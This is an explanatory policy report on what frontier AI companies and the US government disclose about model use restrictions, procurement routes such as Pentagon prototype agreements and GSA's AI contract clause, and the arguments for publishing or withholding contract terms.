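# What frontier AI companies owe the public about use restrictions, government contracts and safety practices

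## How AI companies restrict the use of their models, and how governments buy them

Frontier AI companies develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). Meta and xAI (Grok) are also frontier companies. These companies publish rules on how customers may use their models, and they sell the same models to governments, often on terms that outsiders cannot read. They also report on their safety work, partly by choice and partly because laws in California and the European Union now require some reporting. A New York law will add to these duties from 1 January 2027.

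How much the public should be told about these restrictions and contracts became a contested question in February 2026. Anthropic wanted its agreements with the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) to exclude the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted permission for every lawful use. When talks failed, it declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier endangers national security. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement. People on all sides then argued about contracts that almost none of them had read. Some think companies and agencies should publish the restrictions and the contract terms. Others defend confidentiality, and a middle position is to disclose the details only to overseers, such as legislators or cleared inspectors.

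### Where a use restriction can sit

A use restriction is any limit on what a customer may do with a model. It can be part of the company's usage policy, a contract with a particular customer, the technical controls around the model, or public law. A ban on mass surveillance works quite differently in each case, because different people can change it and different people can see it.

A usage policy is the company's published list of what customers may and may not do. The company writes it and can change it without anyone else's agreement. OpenAI's terms explicitly banned "military and warfare" use until 2024, and Google dropped a comparable pledge on weapons and surveillance in 2025, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). Anyone can read a usage policy and spot changes if they kept the old version, but the policy doesn't show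 which customers have negotiated different terms.

Those customer-specific terms are set in contracts, where they may add to the general policy, relax it or replace it. Changing a contract normally requires both parties to agree. However, the procurement-law scholar Jessica Tillipman (2026) points out in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that the federal government can end an ordinary contract for its own convenience and direct changes to the work. A contractor that objects must typically keep performing and claim money later, so a restriction that exists only on paper mostly matters after the disputed use has occurred. The public sees only what the parties release or what a records request brings out. OpenAI published excerpts of its February 2026 agreement, but not the full text. Within days, after protests from employees and users, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced amendments on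 social media.

Technical controls, which companies collectively call a safety stack, can stop a use before it happens. Training teaches the model to decline certain requests. Separate filters and classifiers check what users type and what the model produces, and can block an exchange or flag it for review. The company can update the whole stack on its own as long as the model runs on servers it controls. OpenAI describes its Pentagon deployment as cloud-only and claims "full discretion" over the safety stack, according to Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?*.

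An AI company has less control over how a customer uses its model once the customer holds the weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said in DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* that the government could do far more with raw weights than with only access to a model. Anthropic told the outlet that it does not share its weights.

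The safety stack is the hardest of the four places to inspect. The company's engineers know the rules they have built in, but a user who sees a refusal often cannot tell what caused it, and the public has only the company's description. Controlling the servers does not necessarily give the company the final decision. If a classifier blocks a use that the contract permits, the outcome depends on whether the customer has a right to demand the classifier's removal, and OpenAI has not published the wording that would show whether it does.

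Public law binds the government even if a vendor does not mention it. The Fourth Amendment limits searches, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act governs intelligence collection, and the Posse Comitatus Act restricts the use of the military in domestic law enforcement. Congress can amend the statutes, courts interpret them, and anyone can read them. But some of the most important rules for military AI are executive policy, which the executive can revise without Congress. The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, on autonomous weapons, in 2012 and rewrote it in 2023. It requires senior officials to review such weapons but does not prohibit them. Toh and Ayoub (2026) report in *The Business of Military AI* that the Pentagon disclosed in 2019 that no weapon had ever had to undergo this review. They also report that in 2023 it declined to say whether this was still true, so the public can read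 the directive without knowing whether the review has ever been applied.

A contract that allows "any lawful use" overrides the vendor's usage policy wherever the policy is stricter than the law. Most of the remaining restrictions then come from public law, along with whatever the safety stack still blocks. Tillipman objects that the government is the first to interpret what is lawful, and often the only one to do so at the moment of use.

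### How the US government buys AI models

How an agency buys a model largely determines whether the vendor's restrictions apply to the government's users. Most federal purchases follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's main rulebook for contracts. In Washington Technology, Tillipman described five common purchasing routes, one of them outside the FAR. An agency can also get a model as part of another company's product.

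Federal agencies most often buy models commercially under Part 12 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which treats a model like any other software on the market. Under the FAR's *12.212 Computer software* (2026), agencies acquire commercial software on the licence that the seller customarily gives the public, as long as that licence is consistent with federal law and meets the agency's needs. The seller does not have to grant wider rights unless it agrees to, and generally does not have to hand over technical information that it withholds from other customers. The Pentagon's supplement to the FAR has a nearly identical rule, *227.7202-1 Policy*. The vendor's terms, including its usage policy, are the starting point, so an outsider who reads the public version has a fair idea of what applies but can't be certain, because the parties may have agreed to something different in an addendum.

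The commercial label also covers products that few civilians would recognise. Toh and Ayoub found that the Pentagon had bought licences as commercial items for Palantir's Maven Smart System, a data platform that helps the military find and select targets. Sellers of commercial items do not have to certify their cost and pricing data, so even the buyer learns less than it would under an ordinary defence contract. The rationale is that an open market keeps prices fair, but this is less likely to hold when the military needs features that hardly anyone else buys.

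Many agencies get AI by turning on Microsoft Copilot or Google Gemini in a software suite they already license, instead of buying a model separately. The suite's existing agreement covers the new feature. An agency that wants special terms for AI has to renegotiate the whole enterprise agreement, so the vendor's default terms usually stay in place. Someone searching procurement records for an AI contract may well find nothing, because the purchase is an upgrade to the agency's office software.

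Agencies can also order from the schedule of the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates master agreements for the rest of the government. An agency that orders this way gets the terms GSA accepted, including any vendor usage policy, and has little authority to change them.

That default changed on 19 October 2026, when GSA's standard clause for purchases of large language models took effect. An early draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), contained an irrevocable licence to use a contractor's system "for any lawful Government purpose", as the law firm Baker Botts pointed out. The June redraft pulled back from that licence, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The final clause still takes precedence over any conflicting vendor policy or terms of service, as the law firm Wiley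 explained in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. It also lets the government run automated tests on the model and suspend its use at any time, as Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. A contractor must notify the government within seven days of any material change that weakens the model's safety guardrails. GSA planned to add the clause to the schedule in November.

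Outsiders can learn more about this route than about any other. GSA published its drafts, took two rounds of public comment and released the final text. It also announces prices. Its October deal with Anthropic gives agencies a 40% discount on Claude, with usage-based pricing and no minimum purchase, according to *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026). Google was then offering Gemini for $0.47 per agency. Civilian agencies were still buying Claude on publicly announced terms while Anthropic fought the Pentagon in court. The clause is public, but the seven-day notices go to the buyer, and outsiders may not see them.

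Under FAR Part 15, an agency negotiates tailored terms, which can cover permitted uses, data rights, transparency and governance. Neither side's standard terms prevail by default. Agencies tend to avoid this route for AI because it is slow and heavy on procedure. An outsider can't reliably infer the signed terms from the vendor's usage policy, and usually has to request the contract under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone ask for federal records but allows the government to withhold several kinds of information.

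The FAR does not apply to other transaction agreements. Congress created them as a pilot programme in 1989 so that the military could develop prototypes with universities and other partners that did not normally work with it, and later opened the authority to the whole Department of Defense. Toh and Ayoub, citing the Government Accountability Office, put spending through such agreements at $1.8 billion in 2016 and more than $18 billion in 2024. The agreements are exempt from the usual rules on competition and certified pricing. They have no default terms on use, so a company can write its red lines into the agreement and an agency can insist on leaving them out. The parties can also negotiate how to settle disputes, because the statute that governs disputes over ordinary federal contracts does not apply.

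The Pentagon used this route in July 2025 for prototype agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Outsiders could find out little about them. When DefenseScoop asked how the Pentagon had vetted the four models, an official sent one general statement and declined to add to it. Even the type of contract was hard to establish, since DefenseScoop described the deals as indefinite-delivery contracts, a standard FAR type, whereas Tillipman and the Brennan Center's Toh and Ayoub later described them as other transactions. OpenAI did not identify the type of contract used for its February 2026 agreement. The Intercept had to sue under FOIA to obtain more than 400 pages of records, which came over a year after the first signatures, many of them heavily redacted. The government removed the descriptions of items it had added to the agreements, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality.

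The last way governments buy models is through an integrator, a company that builds other firms' models into its own product. According to the Brennan Center, Palantir's Maven Smart System contains Claude, which the military uses to speed up target analysis. The government has a contract with the integrator, and the integrator has a separate commercial agreement with the developer, so the developer's restrictions bind the government only as far as the integrator has passed them on. Civilian purchasing has a similar problem. Baker Botts gave the example of a 200-person company that sells a document-analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. Under GSA's early draft, the company would have had to vouch for an AI provider whose click-through terms it could not negotiate.

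Outsiders probably learn least about agreements between two private companies. Such an agreement is not in itself a federal record, and the public can obtain one through a FOIA request only if an agency holds a copy. The developer may not know much more than outsiders do about how its model is used. The Intercept reported that when Bloomberg News asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the company's tools had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 schoolchildren in Iran, he did not know.

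One company can also sell by several routes at once. Anthropic had its own prototype agreement with the Pentagon, and Claude was also running on classified networks through Palantir. A claim about "Anthropic's Pentagon contract" could be true of one arrangement but not the other.

### What there is to disclose, and to whom

The facts in dispute concern use restrictions, government contracts and safety practices. Use restrictions are the limits on what customers may do, including any exceptions for particular customers. Facts about government contracts include who bought what, by which route, at what price and with which remedies. Facts about safety practices cover how a company tests its models for dangerous abilities, which safeguards it runs and its record of failures.

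The case for secrecy is weaker for use restrictions than for government contracts or safety practices. A contract may describe a military mission, and a detailed account of a classifier may help someone evade it. A bare list of prohibited uses carries much less of either risk. One document often contains all three kinds of information. The July 2025 agreements, for example, committed the companies to brief the Pentagon on how their models performed and to hold "risk forecasting" exercises on the dangers of future models. The agreements therefore entitled the Pentagon, as a customer, to safety information that they did not require the companies to give anyone else.

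Published information reaches everyone, including competitors and foreign governments. Its advantage is that people can act on it without anyone's permission. For example, after OpenAI announced its Pentagon agreement, a user boycott helped push Claude to the top of Apple's App Store.

A regulator can demand information that a company would not publish, and can keep it confidential. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to request access to general-purpose models and information about them, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. GSA and the Pentagon, by contrast, receive notices and briefings as buyers, and have their own interest in how the product performs and in keeping the supplier.

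Congress learns what statutes entitle it to know and what it can get by asking. The statutory entitlements are patchy. Since 2025 the Pentagon has had to tell the congressional defence committees when it waives its directive on autonomous weapons. But the Biden administration's 2024 national security memorandum on AI, which requires agencies to keep inventories of their high-impact AI uses, does not require them to share those inventories with Congress, as Toh and Ayoub note.

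Outside evaluators need access to the model more than they need contracts. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, argued to The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they report on the risks of their own products, and that the public would do better to rely on independent assessment. Some evidence supports her concern. In 2022 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's link to Silicon Valley, reviewed the worksheets in which its contractors assessed their own compliance with its AI principles. It found that the contractors tended to leave out even basic details of how their algorithms worked, and that the Defense Department lacked the staff and tools to check.

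An evaluator also needs a security clearance if the use is classified. Cleared reviewers may not disclose the classified material they read, so the public has to trust their conclusions, and it matters who employs them. OpenAI says its own cleared personnel take part in its Pentagon deployment. They may be well placed to notice a breach, but they work for the vendor.

Investors and employees are easy to overlook in this debate. Investors want facts that bear on revenue and legal risk, but they can learn that a company has lost a large contract without learning which uses the company prohibited. Employees sometimes hear about a contract before the public does. *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Altman told OpenAI's staff about the emerging Pentagon agreement at a meeting on the afternoon of 27 February, hours before the deal. Employees can also object, as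 hundreds at OpenAI and Google did by signing an open letter in support of Anthropic's position.

### Timeline

- 14 July 2025: The Pentagon announces prototype agreements of up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* (2025) covered the awards).
- January 2026: Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth orders "any lawful use" wording into the Pentagon's AI contracts.
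- 27 February 2026: Hegseth designates Anthropic a supply-chain risk, President Trump orders agencies to stop using its products, and OpenAI reaches its Pentagon agreement.
- 1 May 2026: The Pentagon announces agreements for its classified networks with OpenAI, Google, SpaceX (by then merged with xAI) and others, without Anthropic. Martin (2026), in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*, counted seven companies that day.
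- September 2026: The Intercept reports on the contract records it obtained under FOIA.
- 25 September 2026: A federal appeals court rules on the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic. The legal battle was still going on a month later, as Wilkinson reported.

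## The case for publishing use restrictions and contract terms

The Intercept sued for the Pentagon's AI contracts with Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit that works on legal frameworks for AI. Vivian Dong of LASST told The Intercept that the public "deserves insight into how and under what constraints" the Pentagon uses the technology. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, is more worried about who decides. Its chief scientist, Khlaaf, objects in The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) that private companies now make choices in warfare "that are ultimately state obligations".

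Sarah Shoker led OpenAI's geopolitics team for about three years, often gave feedback on military usage policies, and left in June 2025. In *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies*, she argues that frontier companies have no coherent policy on military use. She calls their public descriptions "vague by design", because vagueness lets the leadership keep its options open. Toh and Ayoub of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, direct most of their criticism at the government. They argue that even basic facts about military AI are often hidden from both Congress and the public.

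### What they want published

These critics agree that the public knows too little, but they ask for different things.

| Who | What they want to see | Who would supply it |
|---|---|---|
| LASST and The Intercept | Final, signed contracts and their amendments | The Pentagon, under FOIA |
| Shoker | A clear account of which military uses a company allows | Companies, to the public and to their own staff |
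| Toh and Ayoub | Unclassified summaries of AI uses, links to procurement records, test results and the role of contractors | The government |
| AI Now Institute | Independent assessments of risk in place of company self-reports | Outside assessors |

The main disagreement is over whether publishing anything short of the full contract is enough. Charles Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, said that nobody could tell from the small section OpenAI had released how firm its limits were, as reported in Fortune's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal amid backlash* (2026). A definition or a remedy elsewhere in the contract can weaken a clause that looks strict on its own. Toh and Ayoub would settle for summaries that leave out information they accept is too sensitive to release, including anything that reveals intelligence sources and methods.

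Exceptions to usage policies and notice of changes get less attention, but one of Shoker's examples shows why they matter. In February 2026 OpenAI said that a Pentagon drone-swarm trial using its open-source models would have to comply with its usage policy. The trial used a model to turn spoken commands into digital instructions. Shoker points out that the policy could permit or forbid this, depending on whether supplying such a component counts as helping to build a weapon. OpenAI then accepted "all lawful purposes" wording in its Pentagon agreement, and she could not tell whether the policy had changed for the trial. OpenAI could have clarified this in a short public notice without releasing any contract.

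### The claim of people under surveillance or attack

The argument with the most at stake concerns people who never agreed to anything:

1. Governments use AI models to watch people and to choose targets, and mistakes can cost those people their liberty or their lives.
2. Contracts and usage policies contain some of the limits on that use.
3. People have a claim to know the limits on the force and surveillance that a government may direct at them.
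4. They therefore have a claim to know those terms.

Shoker says that "everyday people and civilians in conflict zones" lose most from the present secrecy. They face several layers of it at once because models are hard to interpret, defence agencies keep secrets as a matter of policy, and war produces confusion and disinformation. Toh and Ayoub make a similar point using the legal scholar Ashley Deeks's phrase "double black box", which describes opaque AI inside an opaque security state. They add the contractor's proprietary secrets as a third box.

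One of their cases predates today's language models. SKYNET, an American intelligence programme, searched phone metadata from Pakistan for terrorism suspects. It misidentified a journalist as a member of al-Qaeda because he regularly travelled for work to regions where terrorists were active, and the US government put him on a watch list. He might have learned from a published contract that analysts could use phone records in this way, but not that they had used his. The argument therefore supports publishing the clauses on permitted uses and the standards for accuracy and human review, but gives little reason to publish prices or delivery dates. Publication would also not provide a remedy for someone the system misidentifies.

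Immanuel Kant's publicity principle supports this argument, though less fully than people often assume. Kant held in *Perpetual Peace* (1795) that an action affecting the rights of others is unjust if its maxim, the principle behind it, is not compatible with publicity. Novak (2025) warns that writers on global governance often cite other works by Kant that do not contain the principle. The test is hypothetical. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, it applies to the maxim and not to the action, which leaves room for actual secrecy. For example, a defence ministry can announce that it hides its targeting methods from the enemy without defeating the purpose of hiding them. But announcing a policy of monitoring citizens while telling them they are not monitored would defeat that policy's purpose.

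Kant's test shows that use restrictions must be fit to publish, but not that anyone must publish them. The philosopher David Luban, quoted in the encyclopedia, provides a further argument that the best way to get policies that could withstand publicity is to make it more likely that they will have to. This argument rests on incentives, so it most strongly supports publication where no one would otherwise read officials' policies critically.

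### Contracts that do the work of legislation

Another argument concerns citizens in general, whether or not anyone is watching them:

1. Citizens of a democracy are entitled to read the general rules on how their government may use force and surveillance.
2. Legislation leaves many questions about military AI open, and contracts now answer some of them.
3. What a rule permits matters more to citizens than the kind of document that contains it.
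4. Citizens are therefore entitled to read the contract terms that serve as such rules.

There is evidence for the second premise outside the military. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) warns that "self-interested suppliers" may resolve public debates about AI "in fine print". Its example is copyright, where people still dispute who should own a model's output and who is liable when it infringes, but providers can already decide both points in their terms. Customers can usually read those terms, so the example also shows that publishing rules does not necessarily give the public a say in them.

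The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, therefore asks for "strong, enforceable legal limits" as well as transparency, and argues that secret agreements are no substitute for them. It says the public should not have to rely on a few executives or Pentagon officials to protect its liberties. Shoker likewise writes that democracy cannot survive on the goodwill of chief executives.

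The Pentagon shares part of this worry but draws a different conclusion. Its chief technology officer, Emil Michael, said that the military's rules and policies cannot be in the hands of one private company (Toh and Mullins, 2026, *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*). Michael saw this as a reason to remove vendors' restrictions. Someone who dislikes private lawmaking could reasonably want Congress to replace the contract terms with rules of its own. Until Congress does so, publishing the terms is the second-best remedy.

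In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls held that the rules of an institution should be public, so that the people in it know what conduct to expect from one another. He allowed one part of an institution to keep its own rules to itself if they serve generally accepted ends and do not harm outsiders. A contract to use AI for drafting memos would probably meet those conditions, but it is less clear that a clause on which citizens' data an agency may analyse would.

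Critics can reply that a contract binds two parties and sets no rules for citizens' behavior. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller, who treated publicity as a requirement of law, accepted that secrecy could be legitimate in some cases, such as research on a new weapon. That exception covers the part of an agreement that pays for a prototype, but it is much less convincing for a clause that defines domestic surveillance.

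"Any lawful use" wording adds no rule to the law, which is already public. The government's interpretation of that law stays hidden, and it may not appear in the contract at all. The case for publishing contract terms is strongest where a contract adds a limit that the law lacks or defines a term that the law leaves open.

A disputed government framework for frontier models comes closer to secret law than any vendor contract does, because the state is applying rules to companies as well as buying from them. The advocacy group Protect Democracy is suing four federal agencies over the framework, after asking for its text, participants, legal basis and terms of participation. The group's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) alleges that the administration drafted the framework in secret and is applying it in secret, under unknown legal authorities.

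Sagar, in *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy*, argues that voters cannot use elections to oversee a government unless they have a right to the information they need to judge it. Thompson (1999), in *Democratic Secrecy*, accepts that some policies fail once everyone knows about them, but argues that officials may keep a policy secret only if the decision to do so is itself public and open to challenge. This supports publishing contracts by default and giving public reasons for each omission.

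The records of OpenAI's February agreement only partly meet Thompson's condition. The government released the heading "System Oversight" and blacked out everything beneath it. Readers know the section exists and can contest the redaction, but they cannot judge whether it is justified unless someone explains, in general terms, how a description of oversight would help an adversary.

Other theorists see a legitimate role for secrecy. Bruno's *Democracy Beyond Disclosure* (2017) treats secrecy and transparency as complementary practices, pairing duties to disclose with permission to act in private. An Independent Institute review of Brian Kogelmann's *Secret Government* notes that openness in lawmaking has costs, although it may also keep special interests from capturing government. Neither point weakens LASST's position much, because the records request excluded drafts. The Pentagon and its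 vendors could still negotiate in private and publish only what they signed.

### Evidence for advertised red lines

A company that says nothing about its contracts might owe the public little. OpenAI said a great deal, and this argument starts from that:

1. OpenAI tells the public that its Pentagon agreement protects certain red lines.
2. The truth of that claim depends on contract terms that outsiders cannot read.
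3. Anyone who makes a claim to win public trust, and controls the evidence for it, owes the public enough evidence to check it.
4. OpenAI therefore owes the public the terms that make the red lines binding.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons systems and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit". It also compares OpenAI favourably with other labs, which it says have relied mainly on usage policies in national security work. Such claims have to meet the standard in the Federation of American Scientists' *What exactly does “all lawful use” of AI mean?* (2026), which says that red lines "function primarily as signaling" without enforceable technical and contractual safeguards.

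OpenAI's national security chief, Katrina Mulligan, first promised a fuller explanation of the relevant terms. Days later she told a critic, "I do not agree that I'm obligated to share contract language with you", according to The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026). Alan Rozenshtein, a former national security lawyer at the Justice Department, thought only releasing the contract could settle the matter. He thought OpenAI might know that its red lines were hollow, or it might understand the contract differently from the Pentagon.

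Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, told the San Antonio Observer that OpenAI was happy to show contract language when it helped, but would not release the provision that supposedly kept its models away from agencies that surveil Americans. Carson has an interest in the dispute, since he co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, but his objection to selective quotation is still valid.

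A company's summary of its contract may be unreliable even if the company writes it in good faith. When asked whether the contract would let the Pentagon analyse commercially available data at scale, Mulligan replied that the Pentagon had no legal authority to do so. But The Intercept pointed to a declassified 2022 intelligence report that described the government, including the Pentagon, collecting such data.

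The dispute over "minimal refusal rates" shows how little outsiders can establish without the final contract. The Pentagon released a document under FOIA that described OpenAI models built to refuse as few requests as possible. OpenAI said the document was a draft and that it had rejected this wording. Yet The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and nothing in the release was labeled a draft. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, withdrew the confirmation hours later, and eventually said the document was not final. Neither OpenAI nor the Pentagon gave The Intercept the final text. None of this proves that OpenAI accepted the clause, but the company's denial was not enough to clear it, and the final text would have been.

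Khlaaf applies the same standard to claims about what models can do. When Anthropic described the capabilities of its Mythos model in April 2026, she noted that the company gave no comparison with existing automated security tools and no false-positive rates, according to a press list from the AI Now Institute. The principle behind this argument therefore extends to safety practices and applies to Anthropic as much as to OpenAI.

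*Affirmative Principle of Publicity* (2009) sets out Kant's second, affirmative principle, that maxims which need publicity to achieve their end agree with both right and politics. A red line meant to reassure the public needs publicity, because people can't be reassured by a limit they have never heard of. But the announcement alone can reassure them, whether or not the contract backs it up, so the third premise has to require evidence as well as a statement.

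The duty's obvious weakness is that it applies only to companies that have made a claim. A company could escape it by advertising nothing, and a strict rule might encourage companies to keep quiet. Defenders of publication can answer that silence is also informative, since employees and customers can ask why a competitor has made a commitment and this company has not. That works only if people are paying attention, and Shoker doubts they will be once the story is out of the news.

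### Employees, customers and investors

The last argument concerns people who deal with the companies directly:

1. Employees, customers and investors act on what companies say about use restrictions.
2. A company that invites them to do so should not withhold facts that would change their decisions.
3. Exceptions to those restrictions are sometimes facts of that kind.
4. The company should therefore disclose them.

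The first premise has good support. EFF cites early reports that ChatGPT uninstalls rose by nearly 300% after OpenAI announced its Pentagon deal. Employees have raised similar concerns for years. More than 3,000 Google staff signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. They asked the company to "draft, publicize and enforce a clear policy" against building warfare technology, according to Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026). Google left the project in 2018. Shoker says staff at several frontier companies have asked her whether "lawful purposes" wording protects enough against misuse. She tells them it depends, partly on whether they trust their leaders to respond when something goes wrong.

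Investors have a more conventional claim to this information, because a secret commitment to a government can affect a company's value. Protect Democracy made this point in its complaint, noting that the secret framework was in effect while two leading AI companies were reportedly preparing some of the largest public offerings in history.

Scrutiny can also change the terms. OpenAI quickly amended its Pentagon deal after critics objected, although the parties had not formally signed the new language when Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported it. Altman conceded that the original deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". Critics could object to particular words only because OpenAI had published some of the contract's wording. The episode is good evidence that even partial publication has effects, but weaker evidence that the effects are large, since EFF and others argue that the new wording leaves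 the Pentagon a lot of discretion.

People who rely on a company's use restrictions may not need to see its full contracts. In a related dispute over a California law on training data, LASST compares the law to ingredient labels in a press release and stresses that companies need to publish only high-level summaries. A similar label for use restrictions might list the prohibited uses, show whether any customer has an exemption, and give the date of the last change. That would be enough for most customers. Employees might need more detail, but a company could give it to them internally. Bullock's objection still applies, because nobody can check a label against a secret contract.

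### Whether the company or the government should publish

According to Fortune, OpenAI says that government rules bar it from publishing its whole Pentagon contract because the agreement covers a classified system. If so, the company can't have a duty to publish the full text on its own. But it did release excerpts, so the rules evidently allowed some disclosure. It could also have asked the Pentagon to clear the use restrictions for release before it signed, or declined to advertise protections it couldn't substantiate.

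Toh and Ayoub put the duty to disclose mainly on the government. They want the White House to require agencies to release summaries of high-impact AI systems and explain how they managed the risks. They also want the Pentagon's testing office to keep publishing its annual unclassified reports. A civil-society statement described in CounterVortex's *Civil society call to end AI in warfare* also calls on states to be open about how they use AI in combat. The government decides whom to watch and whom to attack, and it answers to voters, so the arguments from affected people and from legislation apply to it first.

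However, the government may lack the information or the right to release it. Toh and Ayoub report that vendors have used intellectual property claims and confidentiality agreements to make agencies withhold details of surveillance technology. Purchases through resellers don't always identify the original developer. Toh and Mullins add that the military mostly rents its AI, which limits its ability to oversee the models. Requiring the government to disclose would therefore have little effect unless officials secure disclosure rights when they buy.

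Under the arguments from red lines and reliance, the duty to publish belongs to the company, because those arguments concern its own statements. It would be sensible for the government to publish the rules it follows and for the company to publish its policy, any exceptions and the evidence for its claims. Both must consent to releasing shared text, so neither should be able to use the other's silence as an excuse. In the dispute over "minimal refusal rates", neither gave the public the correct page.

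### When the buyer is a foreign government

Most of the American debate has been about Americans. Irion objects in *AI Firms Can Limit Military Surveillance of Americans* that limits on domestic surveillance leave the rest of the world a legitimate target. The argument from affected people also applies abroad, since the journalist in the SKYNET case had as much at stake as any American. The argument from legislation is weaker for foreigners because they are not citizens of the government whose rules they want to read. Kant is more useful than Rawls here because he applied publicity to relations between states as well as within them.

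Foreign governments also buy from American technology companies. Privacy International's *What does it mean when Big Tech goes to war?* points to the controversy over Microsoft's and Google's dealings with Israel's defence ministry. FOIA does not cover a foreign ministry's files, and some foreign buyers have no comparable law or no free press to use it. The company may then be the only party that outsiders can pressure for an answer. It still has a duty to support its public claims, because the truth of a promise that its models will not direct autonomous weapons does not depend on who the customer is.

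Full publication is harder to defend for sales to foreign military and intelligence services. The buyer's country may have its own secrecy laws and may punish the company's local staff for a disclosure made in California. The company could still state whether it has relaxed its general use policy for any of these customers, and which prohibitions are affected. If it has only one such customer, even that could identify the buyer, so it could instead report the exceptions for all its government customers together.

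## The case for confidentiality

Defenders of confidentiality think the parties to a contract should decide how much of it to publish. Their reasons appear in a Pentagon strategy memo, in trade groups' comments on a procurement clause, and in officials' and companies' explanations for withholding particular documents. Several of these are persuasive reasons to withhold operational detail, and one is a persuasive argument about who should run a war. The case for hiding the clauses that set out what a government may do with a model is much weaker.

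### The Pentagon's "any lawful use" policy

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set the policy in a six-page memo of 9 January 2026, which the Department of War (2026) issued as its AI strategy. The memo treats military AI as a race in which "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, similarly said "Speed defines victory in the AI era", according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*.

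Hegseth gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into any contract through which the Pentagon buys AI services. He also told the Pentagon to use "models free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman reads the second instruction as covering the safety stack as well as the contract, since the Pentagon would rather not rely on a model that refuses a lawful request.

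By early May, OpenAI, xAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had all accepted terms of this kind, as Nolan reported in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026). Google could therefore argue that it was not alone and that refusing would expose it to legal and business risks.

The memo also makes "lawful" a looser limit than it sounds. It set up a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute. The barriers Hegseth listed include testing, certification and contracting rules. The board could therefore waive some of the internal policies that restrain military AI, and the memo does not require it to publish its waivers.

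The memo contains no instruction to keep contract terms secret, and Hegseth announced the policy openly. But when LexBlog described the memo, the Pentagon had not yet released the standard clause. In October the Pentagon's contracting-policy office issued further guidance on buying AI, in support of President Trump's directives on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality", as Harper reported in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (2026).

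### GSA's clause for civilian agencies

The March draft of GSA's clause would have brought civilian purchasing close to the Pentagon's position. Besides the licence for any lawful government purpose, it barred AI systems from refusing to produce outputs because of a vendor's "discretionary policies". GSA added that vendors would not have to retrain a model or change its weights, so the rule would mainly have affected filters and other controls outside the model. The draft also let an agency and a vendor revise the licence for a particular order, so someone reading the published clause could not have been sure it applied to a particular purchase.

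After contractors objected, the June redraft dropped the ban on refusals and replaced the licence. According to Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, the new licence covered only the purposes and scope of work in the contract or order. Under the redraft, the parties could also no longer vary the terms between themselves, so any change would need the contracting officer's written authorisation.

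GSA issued the final clause at the end of September as a class deviation, a departure from its own regulations. According to Will, the clause works as policy until GSA rescinds it or turns it into a formal rule. Contracting officers could use it immediately, and it became mandatory in October. A formal rulemaking with another comment period will follow, but GSA has given no dates.

Will's list of the changes made after June does not include a return of the ban on refusals. The clause overrides a vendor's policy only where the two conflict, so a civilian agency may still have to respect a vendor's ban on some lawful use. The Pentagon's policy is meant to prevent that.

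### What adversaries could learn from a contract

An enemy who knew which models the US military relied on, for which tasks and on which networks, could try to disrupt them or plan around them. The work descriptions, delivery dates and performance targets in contracts can contain this information. Facts that look harmless individually may also reveal a plan when combined.

GSA's final clause addresses this problem by defining "government usage context" as records that exist because the government used the model and that, alone or combined, reveal how the government works or support inferences about its "nonpublic activities, workloads, priorities, or methods". The definition resembles a test that Tillipman proposed at a GSA listening session in July, according to Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*. She asked whether information is tied to government use, whether it reveals how the government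 operates, and whether someone could infer this even if no single record revealed it.

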